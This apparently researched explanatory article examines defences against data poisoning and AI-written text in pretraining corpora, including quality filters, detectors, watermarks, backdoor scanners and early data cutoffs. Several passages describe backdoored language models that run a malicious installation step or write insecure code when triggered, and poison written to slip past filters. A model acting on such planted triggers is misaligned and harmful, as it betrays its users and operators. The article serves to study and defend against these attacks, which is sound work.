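Most filters score the form of a text, such as its length, repetition, language and resemblance to good writing. Suppose one page correctly says the museum's lock flooded in 1953 and a copy says 1954. The two pages have the same grammar and vocabulary, so a filter will almost certainly keep both or, with a stricter threshold, remove both.

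If poisoned documents are a small share ε of the text and pass the filters with probability a, while clean documents pass with probability b, the share afterwards is about

εa/b.

Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of the original pages. At those rates, the filters deleted more than 94% of the poisoned pages, but they also deleted almost 93% of the originals, so they reduced the share of poison by only about a quarter, if at all.

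Heavy filtering helps more against a backdoor that needs a fixed number of poisoned documents. If only 5.5% of documents pass the filter, an attacker has to plant 18 times as many. But if N poisoned documents reach the filter and 250 are enough for the backdoor, the filter has to catch more than 1 − 250/N of them, which is 97.5% when N is 10,000. This is why Hu and colleagues warn that filters would need near-perfect recall, missing almost no poison.

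Their experiment also suggests that the poison hardest to filter can be the most effective. In one version, the poisoned documents imitated conversations with an agent and used public chat formats, which a filter could search for. A second version worked far better. It used ordinary documents that mentioned the planted rule in passing, such as a note about a routine software fix that included the malicious installation step.

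Software that looks for unusual text is bad at finding such documents. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. They tried three anomaly detectors and a language model as a judge, and most set-ups found none of the poison. The test used fine-tuning data. A web corpus is larger and messier, so poison should be harder to find there.

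A language model could catch some poison by comparing each claim with trusted sources. It would catch the wrong flood date, for example, if it had the museum's archive. But poison is most effective on obscure subjects, where there is little to compare it with. A backdoor document may contain only claims that outsiders can't check, such as that a company's servers run a certain installation step. Requiring several websites to agree helps only if no one person controls them all.

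Language models aren't yet dependable at this job either, as the CISPA researchers found with Poison Fountain's errors. There don't seem to be any public error rates for automated fact-checking of a whole pretraining corpus.

### AI-text detectors and watermarks

Detectors of AI-written text have improved a great deal. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 24 public datasets. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged none of 9,687 human ones. Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that the researchers asked who wrote each text, also caught 97% and wrongly flagged one. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and another detector, GPTZero, made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI-written texts. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would have about a 5% chance of getting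 all 200 human texts right, and it would wrongly flag 15 million of a billion human pages.

If p is the AI-written share of a corpus, s the share of AI-written pages that the detector catches and e its false-positive rate, the share left after filtering is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − e)].

About 33% of recent English-only pages contain AI-written text. Filtering with a detector that catches 97% of these pages and has almost no false positives would reduce that share to 1.5%. At the error rates Visokay and colleagues measured for English, filtering with Open Pangram would reduce it only to about 13% and would also delete 4.5% of the human-written pages.

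Detectors would probably do worse on real web pages, because those pages differ from the test texts. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports how detectors did on texts altered to seem human-written, and Visokay and colleagues tested detectors in languages other than English.

| AI-written texts | Pangram 4 caught | Open Pangram caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 evaluations | 97.3% | 81.8% | *IdeaLens* |
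| One dataset, unaltered | 97.8% | 88.3% | *IdeaLens* |
| The same dataset, altered to seem human (200 texts) | 78.5% | 0% | *IdeaLens* |
| Languages other than English | 70.8% | 36.3% | Visokay and colleagues |

Text that a model has edited is even harder to detect. In *SnapJudge* (2026), Open Pangram caught 65% of texts that a model had polished heavily but only 13% of those with minor polishing. Missing lightly polished texts may not matter much for model collapse, since a person still supplied most of the content. *SnapJudge* also found that detectors do worse on short passages, so they are a poor way to screen comments.

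Filters wrongly delete pages from some sites more often than from others. In snapshots from before 2022, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 12.9% of pages with English text on the most-linked sites, compared with 9.0% in a middle tier. The errors clustered on particular sites, perhaps because the detector was reacting to page templates, so a filter could remove most of a good site. Detectors also disagree about individual pages. Bestvater and colleagues ran Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96%, but they would have agreed on about 90% by chance because most pages are human-written.

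Desai and colleagues report that checking 1,000 documents, averaging 751 words, costs $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. At those rates, checking a billion pages of that length would cost $27 million or $376 million. Open Pangram is free to download, and Visokay and colleagues processed about 30 pages a second with it. At that speed, a billion pages would take a little over a year on one such set-up, or four days on a hundred. A developer could run the cheap detector on every page and the expensive one on doubtful pages, but this would still miss AI-written pages that the cheap detector confidently classified as human-written.

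A watermark makes detection easier by marking the text as a model writes it. In one common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the software slightly favours tokens from one half. Someone with the key can then count how many of a text's T tokens come from the favoured halves. If the count is g, the test is

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4).

Ordinary text gives a z near zero. A 200-token text with 140 favoured tokens gives 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million texts. But the test detects only text from models whose operators added the watermark and shared the key or a detector. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the watermark out, and thorough rewriting can erase it, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

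Neither method specifically protects against poisoning. A detector of synthetic text would delete an accurate museum page written with a chatbot's help and keep a false one written by a person.

### Tests of the trained model

If poisoned data gets into the corpus, the developer can look for its effects after training. Ordinary ability tests don't help, because Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents scored about as well as clean ones. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that developers can use without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour.

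The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally surround a user's message and collects what it writes. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious strings from this output and tries each one in ordinary prompts. If a string is a real trigger, the model processes it almost independently of the rest of the prompt. The model's output also becomes far less random, since a request for a poem leads to one fixed response instead of many possible poems. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly.

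AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response (88%) and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. The team also tested six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, which is harder to detect because the code varies. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of these. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the scanner would work on a frontier model.

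The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this on their own backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, and only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to it. Their backdoor and Microsoft's came from fine-tuning, where poison can be a sizeable share of a small dataset. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of millions of clean ones might reproduce them even less often. If the trigger never appears in the training text, as in Bouaziz and colleagues' indirect attack, the model has no example containing it to leak.

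Haselhorst and colleagues offer a different test. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. They then give both models new prompts and measure the difference,

D(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖,

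where h is the activity in one layer for prompt x and the sum runs over the layers. A large difference suggests that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

One of their backdoors made a model quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts, using a variant of this measure that compares only the direction of the activity. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, theirs scored 0.78 and a random one 0.18. For a well-known type of backdoor with an artificial trigger, the scores were 0.40 and 0.17. The method only ranks prompts, so somebody has to read the top ones and work out what they have in common. It also needs test prompts fairly close to the trigger, and the researchers had made sure to include a few.

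Other tests examine a model's activity while it runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity. The classifier scored triggered inputs higher than ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, although its training examples didn't include the trigger. This method is promising for monitoring, but it can't show that a model is clean before anyone has used the trigger.

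All three methods need access to the model's internals, so only the developer can apply them to a closed model. None is designed to find a false belief or a preference that has no trigger. If a test finds a backdoor, AI News says the main option is to discard the model. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites specialised training that removed backdoors more effectively than ordinary safety training. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check actions before they run, for example by asking a person to confirm risky commands. Such checks can stop a malicious download whatever caused it, but they don't help with a planted falsehood in an answer.

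### What an early cutoff would keep out

Almost all the text in web snapshots from before 2022 was written by people. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 pages from 30 snapshots taken between 2019 and 2021, and it flagged two pages as AI-generated.

Some people preserve text from before generative AI and compare it to low-background steel. Steelmaking draws in large amounts of air, and after the first nuclear explosions in 1945, radioactive particles in the air ended up in the metal. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore salvaged steel from older ships. *Low-background Steel* (jgrahamc, 2025), by the programmer John Graham-Cumming, applies the name to such material. His collection includes the Arctic Code Vault, a copy of open-source code that GitHub stored in a former coal mine in February 2020.

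The wordfreq database records how often people use particular words. Its developer, Robyn Speer, stopped updating it in 2024, partly because AI-written text had spoiled the web as a record of human language. Wordfreq needs human-written text because if chatbots overuse a word, counting it on the web no longer shows how often people choose it. Developers of language models have less reason to insist on human-written text, since well-chosen synthetic text can improve a model.

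The comparison with steel fails in two ways. The Lab News column *Lab Babble* likens 2022 to 1945 but notes that modern steelmaking produces clean metal, whereas the AI-written share of the web is still rising. Old steel also works as well as new steel in a radiation detector, while an old corpus lacks everything people have learned and written since it was collected.

The protection applies only to stored text. A developer who uses a 2021 list of web addresses to download pages today gets their current contents. Dates on the pages don't solve this, because Bestvater and colleagues found machine-readable dates on only 10–15% of pages, and a site's owner can write any date. Even a good detector may give too much weight to a date. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must predate language models because of a date in it. When it used this argument about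 AI-written texts based on human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 35.4%. The dates may not have caused those errors, though, because changing every year to 2026 in 190 documents altered no more than four of its verdicts.

A commenter on jgrahamc's post wished that somebody had cryptographically timestamped all available data around 2015. A hash published then would prove that a text already existed, no matter who stored it afterwards, but it wouldn't prove that the text was true.

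A 2021 cutoff would prevent some poisoning by excluding the Pravda network, which started in April 2022, and the false text that people have recently tried to feed to crawlers. It would also give defenders years to inspect a collection that attackers can no longer add to. But it would keep older propaganda, search-engine spam and any vandalised copies of Wikipedia. A backdoor planted in 2020 would also remain, although there is no public evidence of one.

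The losses from an earlier cutoff are much more certain. A cutoff at the end of 2021 would exclude 41 of the 71 snapshots that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026. If the aim is only to avoid AI-written text, a developer can keep those snapshots and use the best detectors to remove most of it, at least in English.

The developer also doesn't have to apply the same cutoff date to every source. A corpus could include all suitable web text up to 2021 and, after that, only text from selected sites with good records and few AI-written pages. A model trained on this corpus would still learn about recent events, but mostly from institutions, and a small museum's new page would probably be left out.

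### Did developers hold their cutoffs back?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both had training cutoffs of September 2021, so for a while cutoffs seemed to have stopped advancing. This made it easy to suspect that developers were avoiding newer text because they feared it contained AI writing or poisoned data.

The suggestion has no clear author. Glacial Errata, a newsletter, comes close to making it when it describes language models' "desperate need for text written prior to 2022". But a developer can need old text without refusing new text, and the newsletter names no developer that froze a cutoff.

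OpenAI, however, has publicly described an old cutoff as a problem. When announcing GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was as annoyed as its users that GPT-4's knowledge ended in 2021. He promised to "try to never let it get that out of date again", Business Insider reports. Gizmodo's *New Knowledge Cutoff* (2023) gives the new cutoff as April 2023. An executive launching a product might not mention worries about its training data, so Altman's remarks alone don't show whether such worries affected the cutoff.

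The cutoff dates are better evidence. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so OpenAI had almost certainly chosen most of its training text before chatbot output was common on the web. GPT-4 Turbo's training data included text from the first five months after ChatGPT's release, when a cautious developer would have had the most reason to stop. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI crawled the web until about May 2026. By then more than a fifth of pages probably contained AI-written text, assuming steady growth in line with the estimates by Visokay and colleagues. OpenAI also used Common Crawl and deliberately added synthetic text.

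It is harder to rule out a weaker version of the suggestion, that developers move the cutoff forward but use recent pages sparingly. A cutoff gives the date of the newest text, not how much recent text was used. Sparing use of recent pages would fit the tests in which models knew less about events after September 2021 or February 2023. Blocked crawlers or reused datasets would also fit those results, even if developers weren't worried about AI-written text or poisoning.
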